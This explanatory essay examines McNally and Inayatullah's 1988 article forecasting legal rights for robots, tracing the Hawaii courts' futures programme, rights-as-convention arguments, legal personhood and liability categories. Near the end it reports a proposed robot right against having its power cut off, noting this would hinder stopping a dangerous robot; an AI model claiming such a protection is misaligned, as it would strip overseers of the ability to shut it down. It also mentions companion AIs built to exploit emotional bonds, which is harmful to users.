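# Phil McNally and the 1988 case for the rights of robots

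## The Hawaii courts' futures programme and the paper's authors

Robot rights are claims that a robot would hold for its own sake, as opposed to the claims of whoever owns, builds or uses it. Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, two planners with the Hawaii state courts, took up the idea in 1988 in *Futures*, a journal of long-range forecasting and planning. In *The rights of robots*, they argued that there was a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They reasoned that rights are conventions which many cultures already extend beyond human beings, and that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would change what people regard as alive.

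A court system is an unlikely sponsor for such work, since judges reason from precedent. The Hawaii courts sponsored it because they had begun experimenting with long-range planning in the 1970s.

### How a court system came to study the future

The Hawaii Judiciary, the single system that includes all the state's courts, first turned to futures studies in 1972. Futures studies systematically examines possible, probable and preferred futures rather than predicting a single one. That year the Judiciary sponsored a Citizens' Conference on the Administration of Justice, where legal figures and futurists discussed the future of law in a rapidly changing society. According to Inayatullah's *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies* (1992), the conferences of that decade led the courts to start planning, but they planned around immediate problems. People at the planning meetings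 argued about day-to-day matters such as parking instead of discussing what courts are for. Dissatisfied, the courts' leaders launched a comprehensive planning project in 1979, and futures research grew out of it.

The futures programme drew partly on planning that the Hawaii courts already did. According to its 1981 handbook, *Comprehensive Planning in the Hawaii Judiciary*, the Judiciary applied for a federal grant in 1976 and hired a court planner in 1977. "Comprehensive" meant that plans would cover every function of the courts, look years ahead and inform the budget. The chief justice and the senior administrators set two conditions. Plans must not bind decision makers, and planners must not interfere in the judge's work of hearing and deciding cases. Under the second condition, planners could study what might one day come before the courts but had no say in how a judge should rule on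 it.

The project's planners also asked what the Judiciary was and settled on five "dimensions": a branch of government, a forum for resolving disputes, a public agency, a part of the legal system, and a part of a changing society. The last allowed for speculative research, because it committed the courts to anticipating social change, in some cases before they felt its effects. To build the research programme, the Judiciary retained James Dator, a futurist whose students at the University of Hawaii wrote reports on the future of law. Graduate interns from the university's political science department then joined the planning office.

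### Emerging issues

The programme's characteristic method was to analyse emerging issues, meaning matters that few decision makers have noticed but that could have a large effect. The planners used this method because they distrusted ordinary forecasting. They counted more than 100 forecasting methods, most of which extend present trends or pool expert opinion, and thought nearly all of them miss surprises.

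Their alternative assumes that a trend follows an S-shaped curve over time. In the emergent stage it consists of scattered and seemingly unrelated events, usually among deviant or innovative groups. At takeoff the events multiply and a pattern becomes visible. At maturity growth slows, most of the benefits and damage have already happened, and officials can do little except manage the crisis. A trend is easiest to redirect before takeoff, so the planners wanted to look for trends in the emergent stage, even though there is the least evidence for them then.

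In 1981 the Judiciary still described its procedure as tentative. Interns would read widely and collect new discoveries, dormant matters that could cause large social changes, and unprecedented but possible situations. They borrowed search strategies from the futurist Theodore Gordon, who suggested looking for anomalies that might overturn the beliefs of a whole field, asking what ought to happen, and listing everything that could happen. Court staff would then rate each candidate for probability and importance. Researchers from the university and its law school would write scenarios of the selected candidates' likely effects on society and the courts, and the planning office would incorporate the results into its plans.

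The handbook includes two illustrations. In one, Hawaii requires any large company that closes its operations there to file a "termination impact statement" and to restore the area's economic and human life to at least its earlier condition, much as strip miners must restore the land. In the other, student activism returns when everyone expects young people to stay quiet. The planners placed both some ten to twenty-five years ahead. They asked under what conditions each of these developments, which nobody was preparing for, might happen and what the courts would then have to do, without predicting that either would occur.

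Robot rights have the same form, over a longer horizon, but fit the screening rules less well. The Judiciary expected to pursue issues that scored high on both probability and importance and to drop those that scored low, although the planners warned that a judgement of low probability could easily prove wrong. In his 1992 account, Inayatullah placed robot rights among issues of high impact "but low probability", which is hard to reconcile with the "strong possibility" of 1988. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing how the subject looked from inside the courts. Either way, selection by this method shows that somebody thought an issue worth an early look, but does not make the forecast more likely to come true.

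The planners wanted to make a trend more or less likely depending on whether it served a desirable future, rather than predict it neutrally. They drew on sociological work about forecasts that change the outcomes they describe. McNally and Inayatullah took the same approach. They forecast rights for robots and also urged judges and legislators to plan for such rights "before the issue reaches a crisis point". Their forecast was therefore partly an attempt to influence events, which matters when testing its accuracy.

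### From robots to caseloads

Inayatullah recalls that in the early years researchers met with attorneys and administrators and presented the rights of robots alongside other remote possibilities, such as sentencing in a world of natural brain drugs, Hawaii's secession from the United States, and a constitutional convention that ran out of control.

After what Inayatullah calls an "institutional power shift", the researchers moved from remote possibilities to visible trends. They studied the future of attorneys, the family and particular regions of Hawaii, and above all the growing number of cases. They asked whether the courts would have enough resources and whether they would collapse if caseloads kept rising. Administrators could use the answers to justify budgets, which made futures research respectable inside the bureaucracy. Philosophical questions took second place, with a smaller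 outlet in *Justice Horizons*, a newsletter in which the Judiciary reviewed topics such as genetic engineering, the social construction of crime and, later, the effect of virtual reality on imprisonment.

The programme had other tensions. *Futures and the organization* (Inayatullah, 1984) described its successes and failures to readers of *Futures*. Eight years later, Inayatullah wrote that management wanted one future and a plan, while researchers offered a range of alternatives. He also blamed himself and the other researchers for writing in the language of social science and never translating their scenarios into court rules, laws and policies. The criticism fits the robot article fairly well. Its authors discuss legal doctrine, but they cite mystics, futurists and popular magazines alongside law journals, and they published it where other futurists would read it.

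By the time they wrote the article, McNally and Inayatullah spent their working days forecasting caseloads, studying the effects of proposed legislation and briefing decision makers on technology and crime. Robot rights was the one long-term issue that still fascinated them after several years of short- and medium-term work, despite the ridicule it brought. The article therefore looks more like a holdover from the programme's first phase than something the courts had requested. McNally and Inayatullah thank the Judiciary for "research time to complete this article", so public money paid for staff hours, and they mention no separate grant. They also state that the Judiciary does not necessarily share their views.

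### The authors

McNally and Inayatullah describe themselves in their note to the article as planners and futurists with the Judiciary, both active in the World Futures Studies Federation, an international association for the field. McNally also advised the YMCA on strategic planning. Inayatullah did similar work for the Mid-Pacific Institute, a school in Honolulu, and for what the note calls "self-reliance, spiritual associations".

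McNally wrote at least one other article, *The Planner, Planning and Leadership*, published in *Futures Research Quarterly* in winter 1988. According to Inayatullah's summary, McNally held that leadership matters most and that a futurist achieves more as a "wizard" than through a permanent place in the institution. He was sceptical of his own trade, and asked in comments on a draft by Inayatullah whether planners solve problems or merely hide them inside plans. Little else about him is on record. He is not the film stereographer of the same name.

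Inayatullah was born in Lahore in 1958 and completed a doctorate at the University of Hawaii in 1990. He became known for causal layered analysis, a method that examines an issue at four levels, from surface facts down to underlying myths. He has since held UNESCO chairs in futures studies at two Malaysian universities and a professorship at Tamkang University in Taiwan.

### Legal rights, legal persons and moral status

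The forecast that robots will have "rights" can mean several things, and much of the later argument depends on which meaning a writer intends.

McNally and Inayatullah follow the American law professor Christopher Stone in defining a legal right as a claim that a court or other public authority is prepared to enforce or review. They contrast legal rights with human rights, such as the right to employment or to basic necessities, which people assert on moral grounds but courts often cannot guarantee.

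A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings qualify, and so do companies, which can own property and sue although nobody supposes that they feel anything. In an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s forum, Forrest observes that United States law has never had a single definition of a person. A legal person does not need a mind either. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* describes how someone could create two limited liability companies, give control of each to a separate automated system, make each company a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. This would leave two legal persons under the control of software, which could be a short list of "if" statements or a program that decides at random.

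A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, whatever the law says. Enslaved people had moral status even while the law denied it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) write about moral status in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, arguing that some possible AIs would differ from human beings in no morally relevant respect and would deserve similar consideration. If they are right, the duty to give such AIs that consideration would exist before any legislature recognised it.

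A machine could gain some legal recognition without mattering morally, or matter morally while the law treated it as property. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, notes that Lawrence Solum, a law professor who wrote in 1992 on legal personhood for AI, warned against moving too easily from a legal conclusion to a moral one. McNally and Inayatullah are less careful about this distinction. They say that robots should have rights because of what robots are in themselves, and they also forecast that courts will one day recognise such rights, but evidence for the moral claim doesn't necessarily support the forecast, or the reverse.

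### Earlier writing on the subject

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) raised the question before McNally and Inayatullah did. In *Robots*, he imagined a robot whose psychology obeys the same laws as a human being's, and concluded that whether it is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He preferred to decide in the robot's favour, because he thought discrimination between soft and hard bodies was as silly as discrimination by skin colour. He expected the "civil rights of robots" to become a real problem sooner than people supposed.

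Two decades later, the attorney Marshal Willick asked in AI Magazine (1983) whether courts should treat intelligent machines as persons. According to Harris's summary, Willick compared machines with slaves, children, corporations and the dead, among others, and expected courts to acknowledge computers as persons, perhaps soon.

In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, Freitas (1985) wrote that the law treated robots as inanimate property and gave computers no standing to bring a case in court. He argued that a self-aware robot able to make moral choices should count as a person. But he saw a problem new to human law, because a robot's mind is software that somebody can copy, erase or move to another body, and he suggested that any rights should belong to the software.

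Of the three, Putnam comes closest to McNally and Inayatullah's 1988 reasoning. He treated what counts as conscious as something a community decides, much as they treat who holds rights. Yet they don't cite him, Willick or Freitas. Harris also found that authors across the early literature often seemed unaware of one another. McNally and Inayatullah relied instead on Stone's case for the legal rights of nature and on *Frankenstein unbound*, a 1981 article in *Futures* by the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig. *Frankenstein unbound* had gone through the legal categories that might fit an intelligent machine.

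## Why robots might have rights: culture, nature and being alive

McNally and Inayatullah took from Stone the idea that rights are conventions, which a society can extend to machines if it chooses. They took a list of machine abilities from Lehman-Wilzig and used it to argue that robots may come to count as alive. They do not separate the two arguments, although a reader could accept either and reject the other.

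### Rights as conventions

The argument from convention starts with a short history of rights. According to McNally and Inayatullah, Western ideas of rights reflect Newton's clockwork universe, Descartes's rationalism and the Protestant ethic, all of which shaped Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. (They date Newton and Descartes to the sixteenth century, but both men worked in the seventeenth.) In their account, man replaced God at the centre of the universe and claimed dominance over nature. Formal legal systems then adopted the natural rights of man because market capitalism needed stable and predictable law.

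In their account, the same system also had to deny rights, because capitalism needs an underclass to exploit. They count the environment, workers at home and colonies abroad as part of that underclass. Exploitation is easier to justify if the exploited seem less than human, and Christianity and Descartes's separation of mind from body helped people see them that way. So the powerful decide who has rights according to their own interests. They expect the timing of robot rights to depend on the needs of capitalism as well.

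This history is a few paragraphs long and cites no historian. It also omits a large part of the story, as Inayatullah (1998) came close to admitting in *The Rights of Your Robots* when he described European history as a succession of revolts that each increased somebody's rights. But the argument depends only on the modest historical claim that the line between those who have rights and those who don't has moved before, and McNally and Inayatullah rely on Stone for that claim.

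Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) proposed legal rights for the natural environment, and Harris notes that a US Supreme Court opinion cited it the same year. Stone observed that each extension of rights to a new kind of holder had seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. He argued that people mistake a thing's lack of rights, a legal convention that protects the existing order, for "a decree of Nature". McNally and Inayatullah add that people have defined slaves, women, children, foreigners and "other races" as less than human, and say that robots are in the same position today.

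Stone's point is a good answer to anyone who dismisses robot rights as absurd. If earlier extensions of rights seemed just as absurd, the feeling of absurdity is poor evidence against a new one. His point is a much weaker reason to expect or favor robot rights, because his history includes only the proposals that succeeded, and plenty of ideas seem unthinkable and stay that way. The law has also moved in the other direction. Clarence Morris, an American law professor whom McNally and Inayatullah quote at length, recalls that Western courts once prosecuted animals and things and later stopped.

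Enslaved people had moral status all along, so the comparison with slavery supports robot rights only if robots have moral status too. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper that also cites Stone, argues that the law extends rights to new groups when it faces "undeniable moral evidence", and that no such evidence yet exists for any AI system. Companies are a different kind of precedent, because legislators made them legal persons for practical reasons. McNally and Inayatullah rely on the history of oppressed human beings, so their case needs moral evidence, which they have not yet given.

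### Traditions that include more than human beings

McNally and Inayatullah turn to other traditions to show that the Western convention is one of several. They begin with *The Primal Mind* (1981) by Jamake Highwater, whom they introduce as an American Indian. Highwater wrote that white people limit the rights of individuals because they fear anarchy, whereas Indians do not recognize the individual and so have no strict rules for controlling individuals. McNally and Inayatullah add that the Indian collective includes rocks, trees, sacred grounds and animals, and that people live with nature in a relationship of sharing and gratitude.

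McNally and Inayatullah give the most space to P.R. Sarkar, an Indian philosopher and mystic whose doctrine of neo-humanism extends moral concern beyond humans to animals, plants and all that exists. Sarkar held that mind is present in everything, most developed in humans, then in animals, plants and finally rocks. In his view, mind looks for vehicles to express itself through, and a technology that became subtle enough could carry more of it, as a brain does. They report that he predicted technology would one day have mind in it.

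Their account of Buddhism is short and cites no Buddhist text. They write that Buddhists see the self as always changing, and that it is hubris for humans to claim the planet at the expense of "other sentient beings". They concede that the Buddha never developed a doctrine of robot rights, but think his outlook involves seeing everything as a person rather than a thing. However, the phrase "sentient beings" excludes a robot that feels nothing.

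They rely on Morris's *The Justification of the Law* (1971) for Chinese thought. Morris reported that few Chinese scholars prized law, and that most thought proper conduct follows from the cosmic order. This is odd support for legal rights, because someone who holds that view could condemn cruelty to a robot as improper conduct without giving the robot any rights. The passages about rights are Morris's own proposals. He wanted nature to be a party to court cases for its own purposes, represented by guardians, who act in law for those who cannot represent themselves, such as children. Anyone who wished to disturb nature would have to justify it first.

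McNally and Inayatullah conclude that animals, plants and robots should have rights because of what they are, "as-themselves", not because they resemble human beings. They say that robots need not have the same rights as humans, and they accept a hierarchy among species in which human life is "rare and precious". They suggest rewriting the US Constitution to include the rights of trees, streams, robots and humans.

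An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to establish whether a robot is conscious. A court can protect a stream without finding that it feels anything. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) defends a similar position for current AI. People infer what animals feel from shared evolution and similar nervous systems, but neither inference works for a machine. An ethical framework that requires verified inner states therefore excludes every present and near-future AI system by design.

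However, if rights are only conventions, nothing about a robot obliges anyone to give it rights. Sarkar believed that mind runs through everything, which would give robots a claim on us whatever the convention, and McNally and Inayatullah do write of a return to "a holistic sense of natural rights". One can hold both views by saying that laws are conventions and that good laws would recognize the worth of all things. But the moral argument then depends on Sarkar's metaphysics, or something like it, and a reader who doesn't share it is left with only Stone's point that the law can change.

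### Highwater and the evidence about cultures

Highwater was not an American Indian. His name was Jackie Marks, and his family were Jews of Eastern European descent. The Native American activist Hank Adams exposed him in 1984 in *Akwesasne Notes*, a Native American publication, as Jacobs recounts in *Fool's Gold* (2015). The columnist Jack Anderson covered the story in the *Washington Post* the same year. Joe DeLaCruz, president of the National Congress of American Indians, said that Highwater had "invented and repeated stereotypic and biased information about Indians".

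McNally and Inayatullah published their article four years later, and Inayatullah relied on Highwater again in 1998. Many others also accepted Highwater's claimed ancestry, and major newspapers still called him a Native American author in their 2001 obituaries. Without him, the article has no source for what American Indians believe. His ancestry does not make his statement false, but it was a sweeping generalization about "the Indian" supported by little except his supposed membership of the group.

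A narrower claim has better support. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) say only that many Indigenous ways of knowing deny that man is the height or centre of creation, and acknowledge kinship with animals, plants, wind and rocks. *AI and relationships*, a commentary on a later position paper about Indigenous protocols and AI, stresses that these protocols differ between communities. According to the position paper, developers may think they are building a tool when they are building a relationship that they should attend to. McNally and Inayatullah worked in Hawaii and could have consulted Native Hawaiian thought, but they cited none.

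Highwater is the worst example of a wider problem. McNally and Inayatullah use one author to represent all American Indians, an American jurist to represent China, and Sarkar to represent much of "the Eastern perspective". In 1998 Inayatullah warned against seeing civilizations in "essentialistic terms", as if each had a fixed nature. He observed that leaders can use a civilization's myths to deny other people's rights, as Slobodan Milošević had in Yugoslavia, and contrasted this with Taiwan, where Confucianism had absorbed democracy. The warning applies to the 1988 article, but Inayatullah did not apply it to his own examples, and the 1998 essay again describes Buddhist views as seeing "all as persons".

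Buddhists disagree about machines. Kumara (2025), in *Ethically Charged Machines*, argues for moral concern towards AI from the Chinese Tiantai school, whose eighth-century thinker Zhanran taught that insentient things also have Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. This would close the gap in the 1988 account because a robot would not have to be sentient to deserve moral concern. Kumara does not claim that AI is conscious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Erosion of Human Morality* (2026) also starts from Buddhism but treats AI as a multiplier of human intentions. It locates the moral problem in the greed, hatred and delusion of the people who build and use AI, and hardly discusses the machine's own moral standing.

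A priest at the Kōdaiji temple in Japan enshrined a robot called Mindar as a personification of Kannon, a bodhisattva. *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?* considers whether such robots could count as conscious or deserve the rights of persons. But Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, finds that Buddhism's relationship with AI is still at an early stage, and that Buddhists mostly use AI without adapting it. It is still too early to report a Buddhist position on robot rights, as it was in 1988.

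The argument from convention can survive these corrections, because a single community with obligations beyond humans, rather than a whole civilization, is enough to show that such a convention is workable. In New Zealand, for example, the Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. The law recognizes the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, without claiming that it is conscious. In Māori legal thought, the people owe the river guardianship in return for shaping their identity and life.

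Leibo and colleagues then imagine an AI that has kept a small community's language and history for generations, tutored its children and advised its leaders. They ask whether the community might come to regard this "elder" as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it. This is a thought experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, not a report of what Māori people think about AI. It shows how a duty towards a machine could arise from the machine's place in a community, even if nobody has established whether it has an inner life.

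### Would every object have rights?

If rocks and streams can have rights in their own right, it is hard to see why hammers and toasters should not. Morris's list of future right-holders included "outcroppings of stone". Kumara accepts the breadth of the Tiantai view, which covers rocks, trees and mountains as well as machines, and concludes that AI would not differ morally from human beings. A principle that covers everything equally does not help when two claims conflict, as they do whenever someone quarries stone to build a house.

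Sarkar's gradations of mind are the best reply in the 1988 article. On this scale, a rock deserves a little consideration and an animal much more, so a person can use a hammer without treating it as an equal. Inayatullah took the scale seriously enough in 1998 to call for vegetarianism. A factory robot of the 1980s would presumably have ranked near the rocks, so anyone who accepts the scale has a stronger reason to stop eating animals than to free such a robot.

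But Sarkar's scale has no point at which legal rights begin. McNally and Inayatullah also give no way to measure how much mind a machine has, except to say that it should become subtle, "like the brain". A robot would then rise on the scale by resembling a human, the standard they had just rejected.

Environmental philosophers have faced the same problem. Harris reports a dilemma that Kaufman posed in the journal *Environmental Ethics* in 1994: either machines, plants and ecosystems all have interests and therefore moral standing, or only things with minds do. Paul Taylor, a leading defender of respect for all living things, tried to separate plants from machines by arguing that an organism has a good of its own, while a machine's good depends on what people want from it. A tree, for example, can do badly even if nobody has any use for it. Taylor left the question open for future AI whose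 internal workings closely resemble those of a brain and nervous system.

In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) asks under what conditions *some* robots might be eligible for rights. In Harris's summary, an ethic centred on living things can support legal rights for nature but not for inorganic machines, while an ethic centred on whole ecosystems might include such machines. McNally and Inayatullah need the ecosystem-centred ethic, but they never explain why a manufactured product belongs to an ecosystem the way a stream does.

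The river case suggests a more selective test, which is whether the thing has a founding role in a community's life. A digital elder might pass this test, while a warehouse robot that its owner replaces every few years would not. But the robot's claim would depend on its importance to people, so it would no longer have rights purely "as-itself".

### Whether robots are alive

The second argument is that robots will have the features by which we recognize living things. It does not depend on this cultural material, but it does depend on the kind of likeness that plays no part in the argument from convention.

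McNally and Inayatullah quote a list of abilities that, according to Lehman-Wilzig, researchers had already built into machines or proved possible. Such machines could imitate the behaviour of any other machine, explore their surroundings out of curiosity, react to the sight of themselves and recognize others of their kind. They could also learn from mistakes, be as creative and purposive as humans, reproduce in five ways (one close to evolution by mutation), and live indefinitely by repairing themselves.

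The list mixes working devices with theory, which makes it sound more impressive than it is. Lehman-Wilzig describes the powers in the abstract as "actual (or theoretically proven)". The claim about reproduction, for example, comes from John von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a mathematical treatment of what a machine could do in principle. No robot in 1988 could build another from raw materials. The word "curiosity" is also an overstatement, since here it means only that a machine keeps moving to investigate its environment.

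McNally and Inayatullah cite the mathematician John Kemeny for a definition of life, again quoting him from Lehman-Wilzig. Kemeny's *Man and the Computer* (1972) distinguished living from inanimate matter by six criteria: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a "natural" (non-artificial) composition. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Kemeny concluded that AI machines clearly meet all six.

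It is hard to see how a manufactured machine could meet the requirement of being natural. If "natural" means that the materials ultimately come from nature, every manufactured object qualifies. If it refers to how the thing came into being, a robot fails by definition. The remaining possibility is that the machine is made of biological material. McNally and Inayatullah discuss "biochips", computer circuits that scientists hoped to make from living bacteria. They expected organic computers in the early 1990s and thought these would force people to redefine life.

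Biochips, however, would help only the robots that contained them, not those made only of metal and silicon. They might not help robots as such at all. Harris quotes Watanabe's 1960 remark that a conscious machine built out of protein would no longer be a machine but "a man-made animal".

Kemeny's other criteria are a problem for the rest of the article, because the trees for which Stone wanted legal standing would fail them, while robots supposedly pass. Trees do not move from place to place, and few people would call them intelligent. Being alive doesn't settle who has rights either, since bacteria have none and companies, which are not alive, have many. McNally and Inayatullah seem to recognize this, because they soon move from life to "reflective awareness", the ability to ask "Do I exist? Who am I?" Reflective awareness is much more likely to matter morally, but metabolism and locomotion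 are not evidence of it.

They cite ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It picked out key phrases from what the user typed, made grammatical substitutions and gave encouraging, non-committal replies. Weizenbaum was shocked that people became emotionally involved with it and believed it understood them. McNally and Inayatullah claim that computers performing psychotherapy were already indistinguishable from doctors, "although clearly computers are not thinking".

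If ELIZA's users saw understanding in a program that had none, their impressions are a poor guide to whether a machine is alive or conscious. The example fits the argument from convention better, because a society could change its laws because of such impressions even if they were wrong. Leibo and colleagues treat the tendency to form these impressions as a danger, since companies can design companion AIs to exploit users' emotional bonds with them.

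McNally and Inayatullah attribute the claim that robots are alive to "AI enthusiasts" and do not fully endorse it. They point out that it assumes a brain is comparable to a computer, and they report two objections. The religious objection is that God gives the soul directly to human beings, so robots are soulless, dead and without rights. The humanist objection is that robots seem alive only because of clever language, such as comparing brains with computer memories, when life is really flesh and blood. The psychologist B.F. Skinner trained pigeons to hit a ping-pong ball back and forth, but on this view the birds were not playing ping-pong.

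They reply that these objections may lose some of their "instinctive truth" as robots become part of everyday life, much as household pets have come to seem partly human and to have certain rights. They acknowledge that the pet example is contentious, because laws against cruelty may give a right to the public, who can have the offender punished, and not to the animal. They add that if computer memory keeps growing, robots will differ from humans only in physical form by 2100, though more memory alone would not give a robot a metabolism or an inner life.

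The reply is a prediction that people will stop finding the objections convincing. It does not show that the objections are wrong. Someone who believes that robots have no souls could accept the prediction and conclude that many people will be mistaken. But if rights are conventions, a change in what people believe may be enough for robots to gain them.

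## How robots would gain rights in law

A society that treats rights as conventions still has to decide who may sue, what counts as harm and who receives the money awarded. McNally and Inayatullah took their answers from Stone. They then borrowed a theory of how excluded groups gain rights and a list of legal categories that a court might apply to a robot.

### What it takes to hold a legal right

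Stone proposed three tests for whether a thing holds legal rights. It must be able to bring a legal action, the court must take injury to it into account, and any relief the court grants must benefit it. If it passes all three, the law values it for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to others.

He explained the tests by comparing two societies that permit slavery. In one, a master can sue whoever beats his slave and collect the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave sues, the court measures the slave's pain and suffering, and the slave keeps the money. Both societies discourage beatings, but the slave holds a right only in the second.

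Suppose a neighbour smashes a household robot. Its resale value falls by $2,000, but repairing it and restoring its lost memories would cost $5,000. If the robot is property, only the owner can sue. The court awards the owner's loss, perhaps $2,000, and the owner may keep the money and scrap the robot. If the robot holds rights, a guardian sues in its name, the court awards $5,000 for the full damage to the robot, and the guardian spends the money on repairs. The difference is greatest if the owner smashed the robot, because then only a guardian would have a reason to sue.

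A robot would not need to speak for itself in court. Stone pointed out that lawyers already speak for companies, infants and universities, which cannot speak for themselves. He wrote mainly about nature, but in a footnote he invited readers to extend his analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth", as McNally and Inayatullah did.

Injury to a robot is harder to define than injury to a stream. Stone could price a stream's recovery as the cost of dredging it, washing out impurities and restocking the fish. A smashed robot is a similar case, but an owner might also erase a robot's memory before selling it, or replace its software with a better version. The three tests don't settle whether these changes are injury or maintenance. McNally and Inayatullah expect an attorney to argue one day that a damaged robot is unlike a damaged car, because it talks and people love it. A court could accept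 that argument and simply award the owner more for the loss of a companion.

According to Varner (1987), in *Do Species Have Standing?*, critics had led Stone to replace his proposal of legal rights for natural objects with a weaker status, legal "considerateness". Varner thought Stone didn't need to retreat, because endangered species already had rights in practice as beneficiaries of a 1973 statute. McNally and Inayatullah cite only Stone's original argument and don't mention the criticism or his retreat.

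### Milner's seven stages

McNally and Inayatullah use the work of Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, to explain how a group without rights gains them. Milner derived a sequence of stages from writing about the rights of children, women and disabled people, among other subjects.

| Stage | What happens | What McNally and Inayatullah expect for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | People begin to see the group as rational | Robots must appear to be rational actors with intentions |
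| Ideology | Authorities and the group's supporters justify the new image | Scientists, science fiction writers, philosophers and perhaps futurists argue that robots are a legitimate category of life |
| Changed authority | The institutions that govern the group begin to change | Universities, businesses, government and the military come into conflict over robots |
| Social networks | Potential clients, lawyers and intermediaries form ties | Support groups appear, and leading scientists join political organizations |
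| Legal representation | The group gains access to lawyers | No specific forecast |
| Routine representation | Lawyers become routinely available to it | No specific forecast |
| Government action | Government uses its own processes to represent it | No specific forecast |

McNally and Inayatullah's source is an unpublished grant proposal that Milner wrote for the National Science Foundation in 1980. They call it "just a general model" and offer no evidence that rights emerge in this order. Their forecasts stop at the point where lawyers become involved.

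The first stage requires a robot to look rational, which also conflicts with their claim that a robot need not resemble a human being to deserve rights. They reply that only the Western perspective requires this, but that the West is so dominant that robots must meet its standard anyway. Later events count against that concession. *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* (2023) describes how courts and legislatures in New Zealand, Australia, Colombia and elsewhere have given rights or legal personhood to natural entities, and this did not depend on people first seeing a river as rational.

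Robots also differ from most of Milner's groups because they might take no part in the campaign. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) observed that persecuted people have historically fought for their own rights, whereas in the Great Ape Project humans campaign on behalf of apes. He thought a similar campaign for artificial beings could prevent the robot uprisings of science fiction. McNally and Inayatullah likewise expect only scientists and writers to campaign for robots in the early stages, with robots later joining their creators and human companions in demanding rights.

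### Six categories for a robot

Before robots have rights, courts will have to decide who pays when one causes harm. McNally and Inayatullah take six possible answers from *Frankenstein unbound*, in which Lehman-Wilzig concentrated on "humanoid" criminality, and use them to support a forecast about robots' rights. Harris finds that Lehman-Wilzig himself neither expressed nor encouraged moral concern for artificial beings, and seems mainly to have wanted society to adjust to AI.

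**Product liability** would apply as long as people regard robots as complex machines. If a robot guard shot an intruder, the manufacturer could be liable, along with importers, wholesalers, retailers, repairers, installers and inspectors. McNally and Inayatullah expect difficulty in dividing blame between the hardware and software makers. They also expect manufacturers to argue that a robot is alive and has reprogrammed itself, or that its new owner has reprogrammed it, so the robot should pay. Since the robot has no money, the victim would then pursue whichever other responsible party could pay.

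Once robots can move around, the law could treat them like **dangerous animals** and hold their keepers liable for harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens. Under traditional common law, the farmer must pay even if the wolf had always been tame.

Lehman-Wilzig thought the step from product to animal was decisive, although it makes little difference to who pays. A product is only inorganic matter, he argued, but a court that compared a robot to an animal would be treating it as something with consciousness and perhaps a degree of free will, and further movement towards the "higher" categories would become inevitable. McNally and Inayatullah quote this at length, adding only that whether robots are really intelligent is a political and philosophical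 question.

The argument is weak because the wolf's owner is liable regardless of the wolf's mental state. A court could apply the same rule to robots because they are dangerous and hard to predict, without finding that they are conscious. The rule also did not lead to legal personhood for wolves. Lehman-Wilzig himself later placed the point of no return at volition, the ability to choose one's behaviour. In his 2007 account, ancient law already credited animals with consciousness but not with volition.

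McNally and Inayatullah consider slavery the most likely model, because nations, races and sexes already dominate one another. Robots would be "ours to use and abuse" and could not sue for their own injuries. They foresee a difficulty, because an owner facing a claim would say that the robot understood what it was doing. If a court agreed, they reason, the robot could "pursue his own case". They think it more likely that the programmers would end up responsible.

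The history of slavery does not support that reasoning. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Jewish law excused masters from liability because slaves could understand the consequences of their actions, and Roman and American law did the same when slaves committed crimes. Courts held slaves responsible as thinking beings while treating them as property. They could treat robots the same way, giving them duties but no rights.

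**Diminished capacity** covers adults who are legally independent but less able to understand what they are doing. Applied to robots, it would place some responsibility on the robot, though McNally and Inayatullah don't say who would bear the rest. They reject the comparison because they expect robots to be highly intelligent, though their ethical judgement would be in doubt.

They prefer the category of **children**, specifically the "whiz kid" with plenty of brain power and little wisdom. Here too they don't say who would pay, and they name no particular flaw. Lehman-Wilzig noted that medieval Europe treated children largely as small adults, who could work and face almost full punishment, and that their lives improved as the law reduced their autonomy. He therefore advised against demanding too much too fast for artificial beings, a lesson that is hard to reconcile with a campaign for robot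 rights.

**Agency**, the last category, makes one party (the principal) responsible for what another (the agent) does on its behalf. Lehman-Wilzig considered it "tailor-made" for robots because an agent needs no legal capacity and need not even accept the role. McNally and Inayatullah agree that it fits, but they doubt that anyone can forecast which principles will apply when both law and robotics are changing so fast, and suggest that robots may need entirely new ones. Their doubt applies to all six categories and is not an objection to agency in particular. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) prefers agency to the analogies with products, animals, slaves and electronic persons. It proposes strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and relies on the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' acts.

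### What robots would demand, and how to punish them

McNally and Inayatullah ask which rights robots, their makers and their companions might claim once people see robots as rational. The possibilities include rights to life, friendship and caring, and rights to reproduce, to program themselves, to be wrong, to marry humans, to earn an income and to take time off. They also raise trial by a jury of computers, recognition as victims of crime, protection against searches of a robot's memory, and protection against cruel punishments such as cutting off its power.

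Most of these are human rights applied to robots, although McNally and Inayatullah said earlier that robots need not have the same rights as humans. The right to time off is the oddest, since they explain a page later that factories prefer robots because robots do not tire. The right not to lose power would have the largest consequences, since switching off a dangerous robot is the obvious way to stop it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile AI rights with the ability to switch an AI off by balancing rights against each other and giving the AI due process.

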